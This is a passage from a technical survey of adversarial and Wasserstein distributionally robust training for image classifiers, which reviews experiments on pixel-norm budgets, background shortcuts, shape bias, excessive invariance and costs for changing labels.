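The same problem arises with average budgets. In the first table, the transport cost in squared ℓ2 distance is 144 for replacing the background and 48 for replacing the object, so a budget that allows one new background also allows three new objects. The ratio is also three to one in ℓ1, while ℓ∞ assigns both changes the same cost. Enlarging the radius allows more replacements, but it does not make the cost of replacing the background lower than the cost of replacing the object.

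Sinha and colleagues are sceptical of large ℓ∞ budgets because attacks that large can make an image unrecognizable. They point out that ℓ1 attacks can instead concentrate on critical regions of the image. In their experiments, lowering γ brought diminishing gains in robustness.

### Wasserstein distance between two images

The term "Wasserstein" has another use in this field. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) treat a single image as a distribution, with brightness as the mass and pixels as the locations. The distance between two images is the cost of moving brightness between pixels to turn one image into the other. In Wasserstein robust training, the mass is probability and each location is a whole example. Bai and colleagues, for instance, use a Wasserstein distance between distributions of images but an ordinary pixel norm between any two images.

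The two distances change very differently when an object moves. If the only white pixel in a black greyscale image moves one place or twenty places to the right, the ℓ2 distance is √2 either way. The brightness-moving distance is 1 pixel in the first case and 20 pixels in the second. For an image of alternating black and white columns, a shift of one column changes every value by 1, so the ℓ2 distance is the largest possible, but the brightness-moving distance is only 1 pixel.

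This image distance can serve as the transport cost in robust training, which nests one optimal transport problem inside another. Small displacements and distortions then have a low transport cost. Turning water into forest still requires rearranging brightness over most of the picture, while a small change to a bird's bill moves little brightness over a short distance. The distance therefore assigns low costs to a different set of changes than ℓ2 does, but it still does not identify which pixels show the bird.

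### New photographs and corrupted images

A pixel norm could still help with changes outside its ball if resisting small perturbations made a network more reliable in general. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then continued with several robust training methods, including Sinha and colleagues' approach with a squared ℓ2 pixel cost.

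They also introduced two stronger adversaries. Multi-start ascent can restart the search for each image from altered images found for others in the batch, which helps the search leave poor local maxima. The convex-network adversary trains a second network to move all the images together. Its structure rules out plans that could reach the same altered images at a lower total transport cost.

The tests cover three kinds of change. AutoAttack combines several strong pixel attacks, here with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 contain new photographs of CIFAR-10's ten classes. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity.

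| Training method | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corruptions, average | Corruptions, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 0.20 | 87.12 | 83.14 | 81.92 | 68.41 |
| Sinha and colleagues' approach | 90.08 | 48.86 | 80.27 | 76.16 | 79.20 | 69.74 |
| Per-example ℓ2 limit | 90.05 | 50.26 | 80.28 | 76.81 | 79.89 | 70.12 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 54.47 | 82.23 | 78.45 | 83.23 | 74.51 |
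| Convex-network adversary | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.56 | 80.12 | 82.77 | 73.95 |

Ordinary training did best on the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues present their scores on these sets as gains, which is true relative to earlier robust methods, but ordinary training beat their best method by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.0 points on CIFAR-10.2. The robust methods' lower accuracy on the original test set does not fully explain the gap. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, accuracy fell by 6.0 points for the ordinary network, 8.9 for the convex-network method and 9.8 for Sinha and colleagues' approach.

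The results on corrupted images are more favourable. Multi-start ascent and the convex-network adversary beat ordinary training by 1.3 and 0.9 points on average, and by about 6 points at the highest severity. Sinha and colleagues' approach beat ordinary training only at the highest severity. All three methods use the same transport cost, so the gains from the newer two suggest that part of the earlier shortfall came from a weak search for altered images.

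Even with a better search, the adversary would not choose large semantic changes, because their penalty exceeds the loss they could add. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues set the penalty to 30 per unit of squared ℓ2 distance. A change of length 0.5 then has a penalty of 7.5, while the colour shift has a penalty of 30 × 256 = 7,680. The adversary would choose the colour shift only if it raised the loss by more than 7,680. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so even a probability of one in a million gives a loss of only about 14.

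These benchmarks largely leave shortcuts intact. Blurring a photograph of an aeroplane does not remove the sky, and new photographs of aeroplanes are also likely to show sky. A network that relies on the background can therefore do well on all these benchmarks, so one cannot tell from the scores whether pixel-norm training changes how much a network relies on shortcuts.

Similar norms can cover useful shifts when the coordinates have a physical meaning. Sinha and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart while an adversary perturbed the system's next state, described by the pole's angle and its rate of change. They then changed the physics and measured how many steps the pole stayed up, with a maximum of 400. When the pole was twice as heavy, it stayed up for an average of 150.1 steps after ordinary training and 334.0 after robust training. When gravity was five times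 as strong, the averages were 189.8 and 398.5.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran a version in which the adversary changed the pole's mass and length directly, with each scaled by its normal range. With a heavier pole than any in training, ordinary training averaged 178.6 steps out of 1,000, Sinha and colleagues' approach averaged 278.8, and the convex-network adversary averaged 725.2. A small change in one coordinate in this task makes the pole slightly heavier or longer, whereas no single pixel value controls the background of a photograph.

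## Does training with pixel norms change reliance on shortcuts?

Training with pixel norms can change how much a network relies on a shortcut, even though the changes it allows to an image are far too small to replace a background. In tests published in 2022, training ResNets with an ℓ2 limit nearly always increased their reliance on backgrounds, while training with an ℓ∞ limit had mixed effects. In newer networks, robust training has left background reliance about the same on average. There is little evidence that training with pixel norms reliably reduces it.

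### Why robustness can favour a shortcut

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) begins with linear regression on Gaussian data. The target is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise. The shortcuts correlate with the core features but add no information about the target beyond what the core features provide, so ordinary training with unlimited data gives them zero weight.

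The adversary may then change each input by at most r in a chosen norm. Moayeri and colleagues prove that

worst-case mean squared error = MSE + 1.60 r g\*(w) √MSE + r² g\*(w)²

where MSE is the ordinary mean squared error, g\*(w) is the dual norm of the weights, and 1.60 is the rounded value of 2√(2/π). Training now has to balance a low error against a low dual norm, and putting some weight on a shortcut can lower the dual norm.

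Suppose the shortcut is almost an exact copy of the core feature in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give almost the same predictions, but an attack of size 1 can change those predictions by different amounts:

| Scale of the shortcut | Weights (core, shortcut) | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the core feature | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same as the core feature | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
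| Three times as large | (0, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, splitting the weight between core and shortcut features makes the model harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game between the model and the adversary. If the model uses only one kind of feature, the adversary needs to perturb only that kind, and the other, left untouched, becomes more useful for prediction. At the equilibrium the model uses both, and the shortcuts get more weight as the adversary's budget grows.

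Under ℓ∞, the adversary can change every feature by r at once, so splitting the weight among features brings no benefit. The exception is a shortcut with a larger scale, as in the last row. Its values are three times as large, so it needs only a third of the weight, and a change of fixed size affects the output less.

In practice, a shortcut is an imperfect copy of the core feature. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.8, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the target noise is 0.1. An ℓ2 limit of about 1.05 changes the best weights on the core feature and the shortcut from (1, 0) to about (0.40, 0.24). Under ℓ∞, the shortcut's weight stays at zero unless the shortcut's scale is more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times that of the core feature.

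Moayeri and colleagues also ran a simulation with two core features and three shortcuts. The shortcuts' share of the squared weights rose with the budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2, but under ℓ∞ it rose only when the researchers scaled the shortcuts up. In further ℓ1 simulations, the share levelled off at the fraction of features that were shortcuts, because equal weights are the best choice against a very strong ℓ1 adversary. They then disturbed the correlations between shortcuts and core features. Robust models that used all the features were consistently more vulnerable to this shift than those restricted to the core features.

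The theorem assumes a per-example limit, but the conclusion also holds for the average budget of a Wasserstein ball. For an order-2 ball of radius r, the earlier formula for linear regression expands to the same expression with 2 in place of 1.60. Both versions depend on the weights only through the ordinary error and the dual norm, and increase when either does, so training with either version favours the same models, at slightly different budgets.

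### Tests on twenty ResNets

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. All were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The adversarially trained networks were ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s, and each group of ten covered five ℓ2 limits from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

As on CIFAR-10, these limits are far too small to allow a change of background. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the background change from the earlier example has an ℓ2 length of 84, about 17 times the largest ℓ2 limit. Any change in reliance on backgrounds is therefore a side effect of training against smaller changes.

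The main measure is the background gap on ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes. The gap is a model's accuracy when each object is pasted onto a background from another image of the same class, minus its accuracy when the background comes from a random class. Both sets of test images contain pasted objects, so the gap leaves out most of the effect of editing.

Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger background gap than the ordinary network of the same type. The gaps grew almost steadily with the training budget.

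Robust networks are also less accurate in general, which complicates the comparison because they have less accuracy to lose. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 limit of 5 scored 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, against 75.8% for the standard network. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also divided each gap by the accuracy on same-class backgrounds. By this measure, the robust ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the background came from a random class, and the standard one lost 9.7%. Dividing by a lower accuracy makes a drop look larger, but this doesn't affect the ℓ2 count of nine out of ten, which uses the unadjusted gaps.

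On Waterbirds, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network between accuracy on images in which bird and background agree and accuracy on images in which they disagree.

The ℓ2 evidence is fairly strong, although the ten networks are not independent trials, since each group of five shares one architecture and one baseline. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with an ℓ2 limit of 3 on five other architectures, including DenseNet and ResNeXt. The ℓ∞ counts, five out of ten and six out of ten, are close to an even split, so they show no clear direction on their own.

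The Waterbirds test is also indirect, because Moayeri and colleagues kept the ImageNet features frozen and fitted only a new last layer to the bird images, without adversarial training. The larger differences therefore show that a linear classifier on top of robust ImageNet features relies more on the background. This may be because robust features keep less of the fine detail that distinguishes one bird from another. The test doesn't show what would happen if the whole network were adversarially trained on Waterbirds, where the correlation between bird and background could influence the features.

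Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to one part of an image at a time. If noise on the background lowers a network's accuracy almost as much as noise on the object, the network depends heavily on the background. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 classes, only ℓ2 training did. They suggest that shortcuts have a smaller scale in Salient ImageNet-1M, because a smaller change is enough to make a background fit one of 1,000 classes. This would match their theory, but they did not measure the scales.

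### Corrupted images and unfamiliar homes

If adversarial training increases reliance on shortcuts, it should do the most harm when the shortcuts stop working. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on two datasets. ImageNet-C, like CIFAR-10-C, corrupts the whole picture but leaves the object in its usual surroundings. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

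They divided each network's accuracy on the new images by its accuracy on ImageNet, to allow for the lower accuracy of robust networks. The ratio was roughly the same for ordinary and robust networks on ImageNet-C, but lower for robust networks on ObjectNet.

Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to broken shortcuts. However, ObjectNet also changes the angle of the object, which alters its outline. A network that relies more on outlines could lose accuracy from this change, even if it used the background no more than before. The background gap is better evidence because only the background changes in that test.

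Another of their experiments tests the proposed mechanism more directly. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising one colour channel by 0.25, making most images in five of the classes redder and most images in the other five greener. They then trained ResNet-18s on these images in the ordinary way and attacked test images with the same mix of tints. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate, and their advantage under attack was up to four times their advantage on unaltered images.

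A tint is a hard shortcut to remove with a pixel attack, because turning a red tint green requires a change of 0.25 in ℓ∞, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. As long as the tint still predicts the label, using it makes a network more robust, so robust training rewards using it. Not every shortcut therefore makes a network vulnerable to attacks, although earlier work often blamed that vulnerability on spurious features.

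### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance

In the linear model above, ordinary training gives the shortcuts no weight, so robust training cannot reduce it further. But Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training seemed to lower reliance on backgrounds in some Wide ResNet-50s, which have more channels in each layer than standard ResNet-50s. They say their theory does not explain these cases.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a setting in which the ordinary classifier already uses the shortcut. There are two classes, a core feature that always agrees with the label, and a shortcut that agrees with probability ζ. Each feature is noisy, with values that form a Gaussian cluster around +μ or −μ. A feature is easier to classify when its two clusters are further apart relative to their spread. Wang and colleagues call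 this "feature separability", which equals μ² when the standard deviation is 1.

The values of μ considered range from 0.5 to 3. At μ = 0.5, a noisy feature has the correct sign about 69% of the time, and at μ = 3, about 99.9%.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse exactly because the perturbations change whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage proxy:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the original data.
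2. Move every training example once, in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin, and fit a second classifier to the moved examples.

The ℓ∞ budget is 0.01, and the ℓ2 budget is √2 times as large so that the two perturbations have similar overall size. The two classifiers are then compared on test data in which the shortcut agrees with the label only half the time.

The ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve test accuracy. The ℓ∞ perturbations could improve it over a wide range of separabilities when the shortcut's correlation with the label was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, they helped if the core feature was easier to separate than the shortcut. If the shortcut was easier to separate, both norms could reduce accuracy.

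A rough calculation with averages shows why. Suppose μ is 1 for the core feature and 1.5 for the shortcut, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, chosen to make the effect visible. If the shortcut agrees with the label 75% of the time, its average in the direction of the label is (0.75 − 0.25) × 1.5 = 0.75. The perturbation lowers both averages by 0.1, which is 10% for the core feature and 13% for the shortcut. The second classifier therefore gives relatively less weight to the shortcut, even though the shortcut has higher separability.

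If the shortcut agrees 95% of the time, its average is 1.35 and it loses only about 7%. The second classifier then relies on the shortcut more.

An ℓ2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The shortcut sometimes contradicts the label, so the first classifier gives it a small weight relative to its average, and the perturbation mostly changes the core feature. With the 75% shortcut, a standard linear discriminant (a classifier built from the class averages and spreads) weights the core feature and the shortcut in a ratio of about 1 to 0.28. An ℓ2 perturbation of the matching size lowers the core feature's average by about 14% and the shortcut's by about 5%. The same effect occurs in the game that Moayeri and colleagues describe.

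The two theories therefore agree about ℓ2. They differ about ℓ∞ because a network trained the ordinary way uses the shortcut in one setting and ignores it in the other. Image networks usually use shortcuts, so Wang and colleagues' starting assumption is closer to practice.

Their evidence, however, comes entirely from synthetic data with two features. They also ran full adversarial training, which gave a similar pattern to the proxy, but on the same kind of data. They present the results as heat maps and give no summary number for the size of the improvement. A budget of 0.01 removes at most 2% of the core feature's average, so the analysis is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

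The result is also hard to apply to a real dataset in advance. The correlation in Waterbirds is 95%, so ℓ∞ training might help if birds were easier to separate than backgrounds and hurt if they were not, but Wang and colleagues point out that separability is difficult to measure in real images. Moayeri and colleagues' theory has a similar limitation because it treats core features and shortcuts as separate inputs. In a photograph, the same pixels can carry both, as when an object's colour is a shortcut and its outline is a core feature.

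Both papers use per-example limits, and neither tests how an average budget affects reliance on backgrounds in real images.

### Newer networks

The largest recent comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to adversarial training than the 2022 tests. It measured 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including the background gap, and matched 11 adversarially trained networks with ordinary counterparts. The background gap averaged about 6 points for the ordinary networks and 7 points for the adversarially trained ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

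Older and newer networks differ in a way that the average does not show. The table shows five of the pairs, with the value for the ordinary network first. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and Swin and ViT are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and texture point to different classes.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Background gap, in points | Shape bias |
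|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% → 64% | 7 → 12 | 0.22 → 0.64 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78% → 68% | 6 → 9 | 0.23 → 0.67 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84% → 77% | 5 → 5 | 0.30 → 0.73 |
| Swin-B | 84% → 77% | 7 → 6 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81% → 77% | 7 → 5 | 0.40 → 0.77 |

The results for the two ResNets match the earlier finding. Rounded to the nearest point, the gap stayed the same in seven of the nine newer pairs and shrank slightly in the other two. The lower accuracy of robust networks could hide a small increase in the gap, but there is no sign of the large increase found in the ResNet-50.

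The norm may explain part of the difference. The two robust ResNets have the same accuracies as models that Moayeri and colleagues list with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and the newer robust networks also come from projects that trained with ℓ∞. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about ℓ2 training, which had the clearest effect in the 2022 results.

The training recipe is another possible explanation. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), the robust ResNet-101 had a short, simple training schedule, while the robust ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L and ViT-B went through the training images 300 times, with stronger data augmentation (random changes such as crops and colour shifts). Architecture and recipe changed together, so we can't tell from these comparisons which one prevented the larger background gap.

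A model's reliance on shortcuts may depend more on its training data than on its training method. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes a study that ranked ImageNet images by the spurious cues they contain and found that the training data had more effect on how much a model relied on those cues.

### Shape, texture and background

Adversarial training has a much more consistent effect on texture. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) adversarially trained AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 limit of 3. They tested the robust and ordinary versions on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When a network chose one of the two classes, the robust versions chose the one matching the shape about 67% of the time and the ordinary versions about 25%. Hesse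 and colleagues found a similar change in newer networks, from 29% to 72% on average.

In the table above, shape bias rises sharply in all five networks, but the background gap rises in two, stays level in one and falls in two. We therefore can't tell from an increase in a network's shape bias whether it relies less on the background as a shortcut.

One explanation is the scale of the features. Texture consists of fine detail, which a small change to each pixel can disrupt. An object's outline and a stretch of water cover many pixels, so they are harder to erase. Chen and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of robust networks were smoother and let less pixel noise through. Smoother filters would weaken fine texture but preserve the outline and the broad appearance of the background.

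Their other tests fit this account. On silhouettes, which show only an object's outline, robust training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 4.0% to 22.3%. Cutting images into patches and shuffling them destroys the shape but keeps much of the texture, and on these images robust training lowered accuracy from 58.0% to 34.5%. The tests used only images that both the standard and robust versions classified correctly before they were altered, so lower overall accuracy does not explain the losses. But silhouettes have no scenery, so accuracy on them doesn't measure whether a network would ignore the scenery in a normal photograph.

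Texture may also be a core feature rather than a shortcut, since elephant skin, for example, is a real property of elephants. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s trained with different methods. Networks with higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. On other tests, adversarially trained networks tended to do best at an intermediate level of shape bias. No single bias they measured predicted how well a network handled new kinds of images.

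*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes both the original finding of a texture bias and the way it was measured, using experiments that suppress features in a controlled way.

Reznik and colleagues tested in another way whether robust networks classify images as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently chose different classes, then asked 60 people to choose between the same two classes. The four networks matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, so none was clearly closer to people than the others. The average had to be near 50% because the two networks disagreed on every image and a person could agree with only one of them.

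Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison by showing the same images to 17 other robust networks, which had played no part in creating them. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The experiment shows that networks can resist pixel attacks and still differ greatly from people in how they classify images, though it doesn't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

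Changing the kind of perturbation may affect reliance on shortcuts more than making the perturbations stronger. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), classifiers trained on adversarial perturbations of Waterbirds images relied heavily on the background. Classifiers trained on plausible counterfactuals, which are realistic edits that change the predicted class, relied more on the bird, and their worst-group accuracy was 12% higher than with ordinary training. Unlike in adversarial training, both sets of classifiers learned only from the altered images.

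## Costs for changing the label

A training example is an image together with its label, so the transport cost must also include a cost for changing the label. Most robust training makes this cost infinite, so the adversary can change only the image. This works only if the changes preserve the true label. When the core feature can be changed at low transport cost, the adversary produces wrongly labelled examples, and training on them can push a model towards a shortcut. A finite label cost lets the adversary change labels as well as images. This can protect against labelling errors, but it does not distinguish the core feature from the background.

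### What an infinite label cost assumes

With an infinite label cost, no probability can move from one class to another. If half of the training images have the label "waterbird", every distribution in the ball also gives that label a probability of one half. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues object that this treats the training labels as exact, an assumption they consider untenable in most applications.

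A second assumption is that a correct label stays correct after the image has moved. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states it for per-example limits, where every image within the allowed distance of a training image must have the same true label as that image. An average budget of ρ can't fully guarantee this, but if every move that changes the true label has a transport cost of at least m, at most ρ/m of the probability can be moved that way.

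This can favour a shortcut. Suppose the core feature always agrees with the label and the shortcut agrees 95% of the time. Reversing the core feature costs 1, reversing the shortcut costs 100, and the budget ρ is 0.1. The adversary can then reverse the core feature in 10% of the examples, turning waterbirds into landbirds that are still labelled "waterbird". A classifier that uses only the core feature matches the label on 90% of the altered examples. One that uses only the shortcut matches it on 94.9%, because the adversary can reverse the shortcut in only 0.1% of the examples. Robust training therefore selects the shortcut classifier, even though the core classifier disagrees with the label only where the label is wrong.

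### Excessive invariance

Robustness research usually studies cases where a network's prediction changes but the true label does not. In the opposite failure, called excessive invariance, the prediction stays the same when the true label changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found this failure in ordinary networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the standard cross-entropy loss, so an infinite label cost is not the only cause.

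*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist pixel-norm attacks were more vulnerable to label-changing examples than undefended ones.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often small changes to MNIST digits alter the label people give them. For each digit, their automated attack searched for a similar image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within a fixed limit. They also made some examples by hand. They counted an attack as successful if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit.

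| ℓ∞ limit | Automated attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These limits are well below 0.737, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between MNIST training images of different classes. The distance an image must move before its true label changes can therefore be much smaller than the gaps between classes in a dataset.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network whose prediction provably stayed at the original label for 87% of the test digits under every change of up to 0.4 in ℓ∞. On the label-changing images, its prediction matched the label people chose for only 60% of those made by the automated attack and 12% of those made by hand. The guarantee was valid, but it kept the prediction for many of these images at the original label, which was no longer correct.

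Tramèr and colleagues say that excessive invariance comes from features that are hard to perturb and that predict the label in a standard dataset but not in the wider task. These shortcuts resemble the CIFAR-10 tints that robust training rewarded.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, since a classifier could use the distance to copy the label of the nearest example. But a cost can be useful without being aligned. For Waterbirds, assigning a lower cost to changes in the background than to changes in the bird would help, even if some pairs of waterbirds remained further apart than a waterbird and a landbird.

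### The price of flipping a label

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, give label changes a finite price κ:

c = ‖x − x′‖, plus κ if the label changes

They interpret κ as trust in the training labels. Suppose the inputs can take any real value, and write m = y(w·x) for the margin of an example. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, their result then becomes

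worst-case mean loss = mean loss + minimum over γ ≥ g\*(w) of [ γρ + mean of max(0, m − γκ) ]

where g\*(w) is the dual norm of the weights, as before. When κ is infinite, the last term disappears and the formula reduces to the usual penalty, ρ g\*(w).

The last term comes from flipped labels. A flip changes the margin from m to −m, which raises the logistic loss by exactly m, at a cost of κ. Moving the input raises the loss by less than g\*(w) per unit of cost, although very long moves come close to that rate. Flipping is therefore the better use of the budget when m/κ is greater than g\*(w). For a correctly classified example, m/g\*(w) is the distance from the decision boundary, so this condition holds when the example is further than κ from the boundary.

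Take a classifier with g\*(w) = 1 and set κ = 2:

| Distance from boundary | Loss | Loss after a flip | Gain per unit of cost from flipping | Limit on the gain per unit from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 2.5 | 1 |

Suppose there are ten training examples, nine at distance 1 and one at distance 5, and ρ = 0.1. The total budget is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is enough to flip the label on half of the distant example's probability. This raises the mean loss by 0.25. With an infinite label cost, the adversary could raise it by at most 0.10.

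A finite label cost penalizes confident, correct predictions, because a wrong label would raise their loss the most. If κ is too low, the model learns nothing, because moving half of each example's probability to the other label removes any link between input and label. This change costs κ/2 on average, so once ρ reaches κ/2, the best this classifier can do is set all its weights to zero and give both classes equal probability.

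### Tests of finite label costs

In experiments from 2019, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues trained support vector machines, which use the hinge loss, to separate similar pairs of MNIST digits (1 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9) using only 500 training images. They measured the distance between images with the ℓ∞ norm and tried label costs of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and infinity. A label cost of 0.25 gave the best test accuracy at every radius, and accuracy fell significantly when they raised or lowered the cost.

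They then chose the radius and label cost using only the training data, and replaced the linear classifiers with kernel methods. The size of the gain depended on the kernel. For distinguishing the digits 3 and 8, a finite label cost raised accuracy from 95.2% to 97.0% with a polynomial kernel, but only from 97.0% to 97.2% with a Gaussian one.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on frozen features from AlexNet, an early image network, to detect 20 kinds of object in photographs. Allowing a finite label cost raised mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 69.92 to 70.69. Much of this gain came from a few categories, and the scores for many others barely changed. When they fine-tuned the network's last layer instead, they returned to an infinite label cost.

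In the upper bound for full networks, a finite κ keeps the penalty from falling below a value proportional to ρ/κ. If the layers' stretch factors would give a smaller penalty, the penalty stays at this minimum and small changes to the network's weights do not affect it, so it does not guide training.

The April 2025 revision of *It's All in the Mix* (Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann, 2023) compares two label costs on tabular data instead of images. It studies linear models whose inputs include discrete features, such as a patient's marital status. Flipping a label costs as much as changing one discrete feature in the first case, and as much as changing all of them in the second.

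Belbasi and colleagues tested logistic regression on eight datasets, each in full and with half the examples. Without extra regularization, the higher value of the label cost κ gave a lower error in eight of the 16 comparisons, a higher error in five and the same error in three. Neither value was consistently better, so κ has to be tuned to the data. They leave neural networks to future work.

An infinite cost remains a standard option. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) presents it as the choice for someone not concerned about mislabelling. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) calls finite costs more relevant in practice but notes that algorithms for them had received little attention, which may also have limited the use of finite costs.

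### Different prices for different pairs of classes

With more than two classes, a single price treats every labelling error as equally likely. Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a cat and gives probabilities of 0.90 to cat, 0.09 to dog and 0.01 to truck. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class, and γ = 2. The table shows the loss minus γ times the label cost:

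| Label costs | Keep "cat" | Change to "dog" | Change to "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any change | 0.11 | 0.41 | 2.61 |
| 0.5 for dog, 3 for truck | 0.11 | 1.41 | −1.39 |

When all label changes have the same cost, the adversary chooses "truck", the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability, whereas separate costs lead it to choose "dog", a mistake that a person might make.

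Terzi, Susto and Chaudhari (2019), in *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications*, trained image networks with costs for pairs of classes. They took the costs from WordNet, a database that organizes English words by meaning, so cat is closer to dog than to truck. Their adversary leaves the training labels fixed and makes small ℓ∞ changes to an image to push the network's prediction towards classes that have a high cost of confusion with the true one. These costs therefore have the opposite effect to a transport cost, which discourages the adversary from making high-cost changes.

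Their method makes the network more robust to the confusions that matter most, but less robust to confusions between similar classes. An exponent p controls how strongly the high costs dominate. On CIFAR-10, raising p from 1 to 10 increased the error under attack from 34.6% to 39.8%, but a larger share of the errors were between similar classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the error rose from 70.2% to 92.6%.

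WordNet also contains no information about how the photographs look. Terzi and colleagues point out that birds and aeroplanes differ greatly in meaning but look similar, and their method was less robust than ordinary adversarial training on these two classes.

### Comparing classes by their features

The label cost can also come from the images themselves. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, represent each label by the distribution of the inputs that have it. The distance between "cat" and "dog" is then the Wasserstein distance between the cat images and the dog images. With order 2, the cost of changing one example into another is

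c = (distance between the inputs)² + (Wasserstein distance between their classes)²

The Wasserstein distance between two datasets under this cost is called the optimal transport dataset distance. As *Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space* (2020) explains, it works even when the datasets have no labels in common, such as digits and letters. Approximating each class by a Gaussian distribution saves computation, because the Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians has an exact formula. With a single feature, the squared distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If cats have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, dogs have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and trucks have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, then the cost of changing the label is 1 from cat to dog and 16 + 1 = 17 from cat to truck.

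*Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that the approximation can be inaccurate because it uses only the means and covariances of the classes. That paper and *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) discuss faster alternatives. All of this work uses the cost to compare datasets, not to train a robust network. *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (2024) also uses the cost to compare tasks, and lists a loss function between labels as another possible label cost.

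In robust training, this cost could reflect a spurious correlation in the data. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds. If water backgrounds have the value 1 and land backgrounds −1, the average is 0.9 for waterbirds and −0.9 for landbirds. Under the Gaussian approximation, the background then adds 1.8² = 3.24 to the cost of changing the label, even if the birds themselves look the same. It would add nothing if backgrounds were unrelated to the label.

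### What label costs can do about shortcuts

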